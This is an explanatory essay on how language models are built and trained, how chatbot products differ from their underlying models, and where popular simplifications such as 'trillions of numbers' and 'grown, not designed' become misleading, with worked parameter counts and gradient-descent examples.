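# Where simplified explanations of machine learning become technically false

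## How a language model is made, and how a simple account of it can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of their users have no technical training, and what they know about how these systems work comes from short statements in the press, campaign material, company publicity and classrooms. Some of these statements are accurate, but others are wrong, true of only some systems, or true but misleading. Telling them apart requires a working knowledge of how developers build a language model and what they then put around it.

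Most AI companies publish little about how they make their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models and release the training text, the code, and both the intermediate and finished versions. The models come in two sizes, with about 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable numbers. They are well behind the best commercial systems of late 2026, but the steps in making them follow the usual order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 outlines the same sequence in far less detail.

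### Text, tokens and a network of random numbers

Making a language model starts with collecting text. Most of the text for Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for length, language, repetition and junk took out about 85% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added scientific papers, computer code and other sources.

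A network does arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. A common word has its own entry in the list, while the tokenizer splits an unusual surname into several tokens. Olmo 3's tokenizer, which derives from one that OpenAI made, has a list of 100,278 entries, according to *The COUNT* (2026), a paper whose experiments use the same tokenizer.

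The adjustable numbers in the network are its parameters, or weights. They start out random because nobody knows how to choose good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The network turns each token of text into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smaller Olmo model, and passes the lists through 32 layers. Each layer uses its own parameters and the lists for earlier tokens to compute a new list for each token. The numbers that the network computes as it processes text are activations. Counting only the lists passed from layer to layer, the smaller Olmo model computes about 131,000 activations for each token. Different texts produce different activations from the same parameters, which change only during training, so "the numbers inside the AI" can mean either the parameters or the activations.

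After its last layer, Olmo 3 outputs a probability for each of the 100,278 tokens in its vocabulary. The training text contains the token that came next, so a program can score the prediction without a person marking it. The standard score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for complete confidence in the correct token. Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 11.5.

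These figures are easier to interpret in a toy version, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, which carries out the whole procedure in 200 lines of Python. Its training text is a list of 32,000 names, its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the boundary of a name, and it has 4,192 parameters. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. A summary of the guide, The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), puts the loss after a thousand training steps at about 2.37, roughly the same as guessing evenly among 11 tokens. The program has learned something about which letters tend to follow which, but its spelling is still poor.

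### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the method that lowers the loss, and a model with one parameter is enough to show how it works. Let the model be y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the parameter. Suppose w is 2, x is 3 and the correct output is 9. Squared error is a convenient loss for a model that outputs a quantity.

- Prediction: 2 × 3 = 6
- Loss: (6 − 9)² = 9
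- Gradient of the loss with respect to w: 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18
- New parameter, with a step size of 0.01: 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18
- New prediction and loss: 2.18 × 3 = 6.54, and (6.54 − 9)² ≈ 6.05

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as w changes. Here it is negative, so raising w lowers the loss, and the rule is to move w a small distance against the gradient. A second step takes w to about 2.33 and the loss to about 4.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the prediction is exactly right. With a step size of 0.2, the first step would have raised w to 5.6 and the loss to about 61, so engineers have to choose the step size carefully. For the smaller Olmo model, they raised it gradually over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then lowered it.

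The same toy model shows the difference between a parameter and an activation. After the step, the parameter w is 2.18 whatever the input. The model computes the activation wx anew for each input, getting 6.54 for an input of 3 and 10.9 for an input of 5.

A language model has billions of parameters instead of one w, and its loss is the logarithmic score described above. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus backwards through the network to compute the gradient for every parameter in a single pass. All the parameters then change at once, each by its own small amount. Most developers use a refinement of the plain rule, such as Adam, which Karpathy's script uses. Adam adjusts each parameter's step using a running record of its recent gradients.

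### From pretraining to a chatbot

Ettinger and colleagues ran this procedure over 5.93 trillion tokens for the smaller model, taking one step per batch of 4,194,304 tokens, or about 1.4 million steps. Predicting the next token of existing text at this scale is called pretraining. They followed it with a stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training in general as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters that the earlier ones left. The boundaries between phases are loose. Olmo 3's midtraining text, for example, already included instructions and worked reasoning, which one would expect in a later phase.

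After these stages, the model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training turns the model into something people can use, and for Olmo 3 it had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but the text now consists of requests with good answers. In preference tuning, the model gets pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them (for example, by checking a mathematical result or running code), and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

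The team made several models from one base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the common picture of post-training as a layer of politeness over an unchanged core. Companies also put removable filters around a model, but these are separate from post-training.

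Post-training is the shorter stage, but its importance has grown, and an explanation of AI that stops at pretraining leaves out much of the recent work. The first version of the larger Think model took about 47 days to finish base training and about 9 more for post-training. The team then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to produce an improved version. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, notes that developers increasingly turn to post-training to make models more capable.

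### The model and the product around it

After training, the developer freezes the parameters. In use, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The rule may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same model can give different answers to the same question.

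A chatbot app is a product built around such a model. It usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's words. It may also have a search tool, input and output filters, and stored notes about the user. Lin distinguishes three things called memory: information in the parameters, text currently in front of the model, and logs or profiles that the product keeps elsewhere and pastes in when needed. When a chatbot recalls a dog that the user mentioned last month, it has normally fetched a note, and its parameters are the same as before the user mentioned the dog.

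A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that its answers had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes. In early March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. Later that month, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every turn, so the assistant lost the record of why it had made its edits. In April, the company added word limits on replies to the system prompt, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop with those limits in place. Programmers who used the models directly through the company's API were not affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the weights had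 not changed.

Two products with different names can also share a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical parameters, but Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that detect requests in risky fields and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. With Fable 5's successor in late 2026, one product name could cover three models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of the company's applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

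### How a simple sentence fails

Some simple explanations are false as stated. "The chatbot learns from you while you type" is false if it means that the model changes, because the parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Such claims are often close to something true. Products do store notes, and companies may use logged conversations to train a later model. Similarly, a Claude Code user who complained in April 2026 that Anthropic had swapped in a worse model would have been wrong about the swap, though right that something had got worse. Someone who relies on claims like these will look for the problem, or for their private data, in the wrong place.

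A more common mistake is to take what is true of one part of a system, or was true at one time, and apply it to the whole. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than many people suppose. Someone who tests voice mode and reports what "ChatGPT" can do is describing only that model. Lin finds the same mistake in six popular misconceptions, which range from the dismissive "just autocomplete" to the awestruck "thinks like a human". Each treats a real feature of current systems as an account of everything they are or could be. Claims about AI can also go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web software, showing most AI traffic running on models less than two months old. Those figures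 come from one vendor, and the public at large may switch more slowly. Even so, an explanation of how gradient descent works will stay accurate for years, while a claim about what "AI" cannot do may be out of date before the magazine that prints it goes on sale.

Some true sentences lead most listeners to a false conclusion. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, grants that a language model is "just statistics" but calls the phrase "correct but misleading". Most people think of a statistic as one or two numbers, such as an average, so they conclude that the model is simple, when it consists of billions of connected quantities. Gyges compares the phrase to saying that rivers are just water, which is true but gives almost no information about any given river. "Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model" is also misleading. It is accurate about the parameters, but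 a listener would naturally, and wrongly, expect both to give the same answer to a question about breaking into a network.

This last fault is the hardest to prove because it depends on the audience. Examining a model can show that a sentence about it is false, but we need evidence about readers to know what they will take the sentence to mean.

Every short explanation leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is not in itself a fault. The useful test is whether a listener who later learned the missing detail would have to give up a conclusion. Quanta Magazine describes a nudge to the parameters after each attempted prediction and does not mention batches. Taken literally, this overstates the number of updates for Olmo 3 by a factor of about four million, but a reader who later learns about batches has nothing important to unlearn. Saying "word" for "token" is also harmless for most purposes,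 but it misleads someone who asks why chatbots used to miscount the letters in a word, because the answer lies in how the tokenizer splits words. Karpathy's remark that beyond his 200 lines "everything else is just efficiency" is fair for a programmer who wants to know how a model of this type trains and runs. A reader who took it as an account of ChatGPT would miss post-training, and would misunderstand where the chatbot's manners and much of its skill in mathematics come from.

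Four questions are enough to tell these cases apart:

1. Is the sentence literally true?
2. Of which systems is it true, and when?
3. What will a listener conclude from it?
4. What could someone say instead at the same length?

The fourth keeps the comparison fair. A careful paragraph will always be better than a six-word slogan, but knowing that doesn't help a journalist who has room for only six words.

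Seven sentences, in various wordings, make up much of what the public hears about how AI works, and the four questions apply to each of them:

- An AI is trillions of numbers.
- AI is grown, or found, and not designed.
- Training is a ball rolling downhill.
- Nobody understands how AI works.
- AI only predicts the next word.
- A model is a copy of its training data.
- An AI taught itself something it was never trained on.

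## The claim that an AI is trillions of numbers

Writers use the claim that an AI is trillions of numbers both to make AI sound impressive and to make it sound ordinary. Heaven's *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?* (2026), an explainer for MIT Technology Review, introduces parameters as "the mysterious numbers that make your favorite AI models tick". IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) says more plainly that in its "raw anatomy, AI is just numbers". These numbers are parameters, and anyone can count them for a model whose dimensions are public.

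### Counting one model

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model that Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. *A Full Description of an LLM* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) goes through its workings step by step and gives nearly all the dimensions needed for a full count of its parameters. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone.

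The model stores a row of 16,384 numbers for each of its 128,256 tokens. The rows for a text's tokens pass through 126 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, the layer turns each token's numbers into 128 queries, 8 keys and 8 values, each a list of 128 numbers. It compares a token's queries with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in. The numbers for "right" can therefore come to reflect whether the earlier words were about hands or answers. The query and output matrices have 16,384 × 16,384 parameters each, and the key and value matrices have 16,384 × 1,024 each, for a total of 570,425,344 attention parameters per layer.

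The feed-forward part uses two matrices to expand each token's list to 53,248 numbers and a third to compress it again. Normalisation rescales the list before each part and once more at the end, 253 times in all, each time using one learned scale for each of the 16,384 positions in the list. An output table then converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
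|---|---|---|
| Token table | 128,256 × 16,384 | 2,101,346,304 |
| Attention | 126 × 570,425,344 | 71,873,593,344 |
| Feed-forward | 126 × 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 329,772,957,696 |
| Normalisation | 253 × 16,384 | 4,145,152 |
| Output table | 16,384 × 128,256 | 2,101,346,304 |
| Total | | 405,853,388,800 |

"Trillions" is therefore false of Llama 3.1 405B, which has about two-fifths of one trillion.

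Yudkowsky and Soares are careful explainers, but the recount shows some slips. They print 2,101,248,000 for the token table, which is 98,304 too low. Their figure is exactly 128,250 × 16,384, so it omits six tokens. This error won't mislead anyone. They also write that normalisation accounts for "lots and lots of parameters", when its share is 0.001%, or about one parameter in 98,000. A reader who took the phrase literally would think normalisation was a major component of the model and would later have to unlearn that. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* puts normalisation and other small parts at under 2% of a typical mid-sized model. That is also true of Llama, but 2% is 2,000 times normalisation's actual share.

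Their account of attention contains a more serious mistake. They say each of the 128 queries looks for the best match among a token's 8 keys. In fact, each group of sixteen queries shares one of those keys, and the search runs across tokens. Their next paragraph describes the search correctly.

### Models with more than a trillion parameters

Several models released in 2026 have more than a trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), a paper on the model of the same name from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a total of 2.8 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion for the preview of its V4 Pro, and the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that the page for the final release lists 1.7 trillion. The French company Mistral describes its Large 4 as a one-trillion-parameter model, and *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives a more exact 1.05 trillion. "Trillions" strictly means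 at least two trillion, and of these models only Kimi K3 has that many.

All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which the total number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation the model does. Most layers in such a model have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single larger one. A small set of parameters, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's current numbers. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Nobody assigns the experts to subjects, and training sets the router's parameters along with all the others. For each token, Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, and Kimi's model card lists two more that every token uses. The next token may go to different experts, so the computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters available even though it uses only a small fraction of them for each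 token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active for each token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 406 billion | 404 billion | 99.5% |

The figure for Mistral's active parameters comes from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Llama is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for each token except the unneeded rows of its token table. It has about a seventh of Kimi K3's parameters but uses nearly four times as many for each token. Kimi K3 does less arithmetic per word than Llama, though someone who hears that it is seven times bigger will probably assume it does more. The fraction of parameters used per token is also changing quickly. In 2025, Yudkowsky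 and Soares wrote that newer large models tried to use a quarter or an eighth of their parameters per token, while the three mixture-of-experts models in the table use between a twentieth and a thirty-third.

### Sizes that companies do not publish

Most people who hear that an AI is trillions of numbers will think of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but the companies behind these products do not publish the sizes of their leading models. OpenAI used to publish them. Technically's *model parameters*, an explainer for non-engineers, lists 117 million parameters for GPT-1, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3, but has only estimates from GPT-4 onwards. IBM describes the two trillion often quoted for GPT-4 as a rumour. xAI is an exception among the makers of closed models. According to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), it gave a figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok V9-Medium,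 about three times the size of the model then in use. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Grok 4.5 is built on that base.

Outsiders can try to infer the other sizes from behaviour. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, starts from the observation that larger models are better at reciting famous texts. Nearly every developer trains on *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, so differences in recall should mostly reflect differences in size. The method has four steps:

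1. Take passages of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts and ask the model for the next word. Do the same with four obscure texts, as a baseline for general skill at prediction.
2. Collect the accuracies, with and without the baseline subtracted, into a list of 444 numbers for each model.
3. Reduce the list to a single score z, the weighted sum that best separates the models from one another.
4. Fit a curve to 19 dense models of known size. The best fit was 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters, so one extra point of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9.

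When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two. Half the predicted size is therefore a cautious lower bound. A separate test compares the unknown model with each dense model, text by text, and the size of the largest one it clearly beats is another lower bound. The final figure is the higher of the two.

The lower bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, but they were often far too low, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true total. The halving was also necessary. Without it, the estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion parameters, but the model has 176 billion. This contradicts Nikolić's argument that the unhalved estimate cannot exceed the total size of a mixture-of-experts model.

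Among 21 closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion parameters. It could still have a trillion or more, since the bound for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, was only 405 billion. Nikolić also found the same bound, 111 billion, for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and suggests that OpenAI may have kept its models under a fixed ceiling. The evidence for this is weak, because four open models in the study had exactly the same bound, though their true sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion.

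Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts, such as the founding year of a minor museum. A model cannot work out such a fact by reasoning, so it must have stored it. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models and estimates that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open model of the time, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The 90% interval extends about a factor of three in either direction, so an estimate of one trillion means between 330 billion and three trillion. For one of OpenAI's small models, Nikolić reports a lower bound of 12 billion parameters, while Li's method had given an estimate of 137 billion. Both could be right, but they leave the model's size very uncertain.

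A journalist can write that Kimi K3 has "trillions" of numbers and that Grok 4.5 and Mistral Large 4 each have "more than a trillion". For the largest versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, "probably more than a trillion" is a reasonable guess, and the journalist should tell readers that it is a guess.

### What the numbers for a word mean

Even if the count is right, a listener may conclude that the numbers are gibberish. Yudkowsky and Soares print the start of Llama's row for the word "right", which begins −0.0009, 0.0109, 0.0010, −0.0043. They write that "nobody on the face of the Earth presently knows" what these numbers mean.

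This is close to true of each number taken alone, but single numbers are the wrong place to look for meaning. An invented example with two numbers per row shows why. The rotation in the table turns each pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

| Word | Original row | Row after rotation | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | 10 |
| cat | (5, 10) | (−5, 10) | 5 |
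| loan | (−10, 5) | (−10, −5) | −10 |

In the original rows, the first number looks like a score for being an animal, because it is positive for "dog" and "cat" and negative for "loan". After the rotation, it no longer fits that pattern, because it is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". The rotation doesn't change the distance from "dog" to "cat", which is about 7.1, or from "dog" to "loan", which is 20. The last column also recovers the original animal scores exactly, by multiplying the two rotated numbers by the weights 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results. These weights define the direction that holds the information about animals. In the original rows, that direction happened to line up with the first number.

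An engineer could do the same to Llama by folding the normalisation scales into the matrices that follow them, then rotating every row of the token table and adjusting the matrices in all 126 layers to match. Nearly every number in the row for "right" would change, but the model's output would stay the same apart from rounding errors. So nobody can work out from the model's behaviour what the fourth number in the row means. The numbers in the middle of the feed-forward part can't be rotated this way, because the network applies a curved function to each one separately, and single numbers there sometimes do have a recognisable meaning.

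IBM explains the point with a census-taker who asks the word "dog" to rate itself for "animalness" and "foodness", one column at a time. The article then drops this picture, because GPT-3 has no column for animals. Instead, animal words tend to have similar patterns across all 12,288 columns, and food words tend to share a different pattern. IBM also cites a famous Google result, in which the numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", come out close to the numbers for "queen". The result is real but slightly overstated, because the usual test excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the closest word is often "king" itself.

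To read a direction more reliably, a researcher can take the rows for several hundred animal words and several hundred other words, fit weights that separate the two groups, and try the weights on new words. If the weights separate the new words too, the rows contain information about which words name animals. To test whether the model also uses that information, researchers in mechanistic interpretability change activations along the direction and watch the output.

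The row for a word also holds only part of its meaning. Llama looks up the same 16,384 numbers for "right" in "right hand" and "right answer", and the difference in meaning appears only in the activations of later layers. Soares read out 32 of the numbers and expected to understand no more after reading out all of them. That is surely correct, but using a program to compare the row with the other 128,255 rows would reveal something about which words the model treats as similar.

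### "Only numbers" and "so many numbers"

Knowing that an AI is made only of numbers is not enough to conclude, as some people do, that it cannot think. Before training, Llama already had all of its 405,853,388,800 parameters in the same arrangement, but their values were random and it produced nonsense. After training, it could hold a conversation. The description "only numbers" is equally true of both versions, so we can't use it to work out what either one can do.

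Showing that no language model can think requires a further premise. The philosopher John Searle supplied one in 1980 with his Chinese room argument, which holds that following rules for handling symbols is never enough for understanding them. Others argue that thought requires a body. Both arguments are serious but disputed, and neither depends on the number or nature of the parameters.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument that an AI can't think because it is "just" numbers by pointing out that a neuron is "just" chemistry in the same sense. The comparison shows that the inference is bad, because it would also prove that people can't think, but it doesn't show that Llama thinks. They add that Llama has "really rather a lot of numbers", which supports their case less than it seems to, since an untrained Llama has just as many. Their better point is that the parts have to be "arranged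 just so".

Others hear how many numbers there are and conclude that nobody could ever understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage that conclusion with comparisons of scale, such as a spreadsheet half the size of Manhattan. They calculate that reciting all of Llama's parameters aloud at 150 numbers a minute would take 5,133 years. Soares managed 32 numbers in just over two minutes, and at that pace it would take about 50,000 years.

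Size alone is a weak reason to think a model can't be understood. A one-terabyte disk of holiday videos holds a trillion bytes, and its owner knows what is on it. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any model has parameters, and an engineer can predict its pressure from its temperature and density. A large system is understandable when it has structure that a shorter description can capture. Karpathy's toy model has only 4,192 parameters, few enough to print on a handful of pages, but reading them would not show which spelling habits the model had learned. Networks are hard to understand because their numbers only do anything in combination. Judging how much structure researchers have found in those combinations requires evidence other than the parameter count.

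### Parameters and synapses

Explainers often compare a model's parameter count with the number of synapses in the brain. The explainer Technically says the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses and calls them "the biological equivalent of parameters". Yudkowsky and Soares use the same figure and conclude that Llama is not yet as large as a brain. By that estimate, a brain has about 246 synapses for every parameter in Llama and about 36 for every parameter in Kimi K3.

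Comparing parameters to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, has some basis, because learning changes the strength of synapses much as training changes a network's parameters. But a synapse is a living structure whose effect depends on its chemistry and recent activity, while a parameter is a single stored number. Synapses also keep changing as a person thinks and talks, unlike a model's parameters, which stay fixed while it answers. Each synapse connects one particular pair of cells, whereas a computer reuses the same parameters for every token in a text. For a mixture-of-experts model, it is also unclear whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. Counting only the active ones raises the ratio of synapses to parameters for Kimi K3 from 36 to about 960.

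The greater danger is that listeners will treat the ratio as a measure of progress and conclude that a model with 100 trillion parameters would be as intelligent as a person. Parameter counts do not track ability that closely. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that by the summer of 2025 some open models were smarter than Llama 3.1 405B despite having fewer parameters. Size is a better guide to how many obscure facts a model can recall. Li found that this number has hardly changed over time for open models of a given size, and that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict it better than its active ones do. By contrast, Li cites research in which reasoning ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months.

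### What to say instead

"Chatbots run on billions of trained numbers" is only one word longer than "An AI is trillions of numbers." It is true of both the small Olmo model and Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters are 2,800 billion, and it doesn't require guessing the sizes that companies keep secret. "Run on" allows for the other parts of the product, and "trained" distinguishes the model from a random list of the same length. A writer with more space could use a longer sentence: "The model behind a chatbot is a set of billions or even trillions of numbers that mean little individually but that training has adjusted to work together."

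## The claim that AI is grown or found, not designed

A model's parameters start with random values, and nobody chooses the values that replace them. People often explain this by saying that AI is grown, or found, not designed. The chief executive of Anthropic uses the phrase to argue for more research into how models work, while campaigners use it to argue that companies like Anthropic should stop.

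### Two phrases with different origins

"Grown" comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Olah said of neural networks that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". He described the architecture as a scaffold and the training objective as a light, with circuits growing along the scaffold towards the light. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the idea to a wider public in April 2025 with *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which quotes Olah's view that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The words "more than" qualify the claim. Olah's interview remark is unqualified, as is "grown, not crafted", the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

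The word "found" comes from descriptions of training as a search. In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Karpathy explained that the programmer states a goal and writes a rough skeleton of a program (the architecture), and a computer then searches for settings that make the skeleton meet the goal. He gave the same description in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the idea a slogan in *AI is found, not designed*, where she writes that engineers craft only the process that finds "AI minds" and don't program the AI "at all".

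The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has used the gardening metaphor but has mixed feelings about it. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he points out that people who can't explain how a toaster oven works still assume that someone can. That assumption fails for language models, and the metaphor quickly conveys how people can create something without fully understanding it. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds and water but doesn't directly control the growth. The verb "grow" can also describe human work, since plants grow but people also grow plants. Trott's reservation is that the metaphor doesn't explain what engineers fail to understand, or why. He suggests saying instead that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

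The metaphor is also misleading about the starting point. A seed's genome largely determines what kind of plant it will become, and biologists had to discover the rules of its growth. An untrained network contains random numbers, and people invented the rule that changes them.

### What people choose and what training settles

Elmore's "at all" is false as stated, because people make a great many decisions about a model.

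| | People choose | Training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number of layers, the length of the lists, the operations | What each layer comes to compute |
| Pretraining | The sources of text, the filters, the loss | Which facts and patterns the parameters store |
| Optimiser | The method, the step size, the batch size | The final value of every parameter |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences, scored tasks, written principles | How the model carries these lessons over to new situations |

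Meta's engineers chose the number of layers and a few other dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, and training determined the values of all 406 billion parameters. Design decisions have more effect than their number suggests, though. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct come from the same base model, and they answer differently because the team decided they should.

Written principles are the most ambitious of these choices. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that explains how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why, and it uses the document in training. Developers cannot write a principle directly into a model's parameters. They can only use it to write or score training material, and the model may then learn the intended principle or something that merely resembles it.

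Engineers can also choose a part without understanding why it works. Llama's feed-forward layers use a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers selected by training networks with many variants and keeping the ones that worked best. Their paper, quoted in *A Full Description of an LLM*, offers no explanation for the formula's success and credits it to "divine benevolence".

The claim that AI is grown is true, at most, of the trained model inside a chatbot product. The system prompt, the filters and the search tool around it are ordinary instructions and software, which someone can read and edit line by line.

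### A search that follows the slope

Elmore describes training as "a huge search of all of the possible configurations" of the parameters. This can't be literally true, even for Karpathy's toy model with 4,192 parameters. If each parameter could take only two values, there would be about 10^1262 combinations, and training visits about a thousand. Elmore then gives a more accurate explanation, which is that the space is too big to test, so gradient descent follows the local slope instead.

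The one-parameter model from earlier shows what the gradient contributes. It had w = 2, an input of 3, a correct output of 9 and a loss of 9. Suppose that instead of computing the gradient, a program moves w up or down by 0.1 at random and keeps the change only if the loss doesn't rise.

- Up: w = 2.1, the output is 6.3 and the loss is 7.29, so the program keeps the change.
- Down: w = 1.9, the output is 5.7 and the loss is 10.89, so the program discards it.

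The average of the two outcomes is a move of +0.05, in the same direction as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the same result for neural networks of any architecture. Their procedure adds a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to every parameter at once. If the program rejects every change that raises the loss, in the limit of small changes the network moves an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, down the slope per trial, and the rest of its movement is noise.

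Their formula also shows why nobody trains large models this way. A random change to N parameters has a length of about σ√N, of which only 0.4σ takes the model downhill. For the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters, √N is about 84,000. If the steps are small, a gradient step of the same length makes as much progress as about 210,000 random trials. Backpropagation finds the direction for that step in a single pass.

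Pure guessing is even worse because it doesn't build on earlier successes. *AutoML-Zero*, a 2020 paper from Google Research, describes a computer search for learning algorithms among short programs, in which evolution was up to tens of thousands of times faster than random search. The evolving programs eventually included gradient descent, although the researchers had not supplied the gradient.

"Found" is right in that training is a search, but wrong if it suggests that a finished model existed before training. Every setting of the parameters exists as a mathematical possibility, just as every novel exists among the possible strings of letters, yet we still say that a novelist wrote it. Training builds a model through many small corrections, each of which depends on text and scoring rules that people selected.

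### Where the comparison with evolution breaks

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent". There is real mathematics behind this. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in one form:

change = M × f + b + noise

In natural selection, f is the slope of fitness with respect to the organisms' traits, and M is the variation in those traits across the population. In plain gradient descent, f is the downhill slope of the loss and M is just the step size. The term b covers extras such as momentum. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Russell Lande's equation from 1970s biology already describes a population's average traits as climbing a gradient.

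But two processes can share an equation and still produce very different things. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The equation's terms also behave differently in the two processes. A population with no genetic variation in some direction can't evolve that way, however great the advantage, while gradient descent can adjust any parameter that affects the loss. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues applies to a single network that mutates in small steps. It doesn't cover mutations that change a network's structure or populations that exchange material, and real evolution has both.

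A bigger difference is what the search changes. Evolution changes genomes, and each brain a genome builds learns nearly everything afresh and loses it at death, apart from what it has passed on through culture. Training directly changes the parameters that hold a model's knowledge. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps inside a model, delete it, and then take one step in an outer search, as they would if training worked like evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues from this difference that human evolution is a very poor guide to what AI training will produce.

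Experiments also suggest that the method of search affects the result. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) used evolution to find internal representations for classifying small images, then trained networks to reproduce them. These networks approached the accuracy of ordinary gradient-trained networks on three standard image sets, but they were qualitatively different, and their representations developed along a different path. The final networks also learned by gradient descent, so this is only indirect evidence about evolution.

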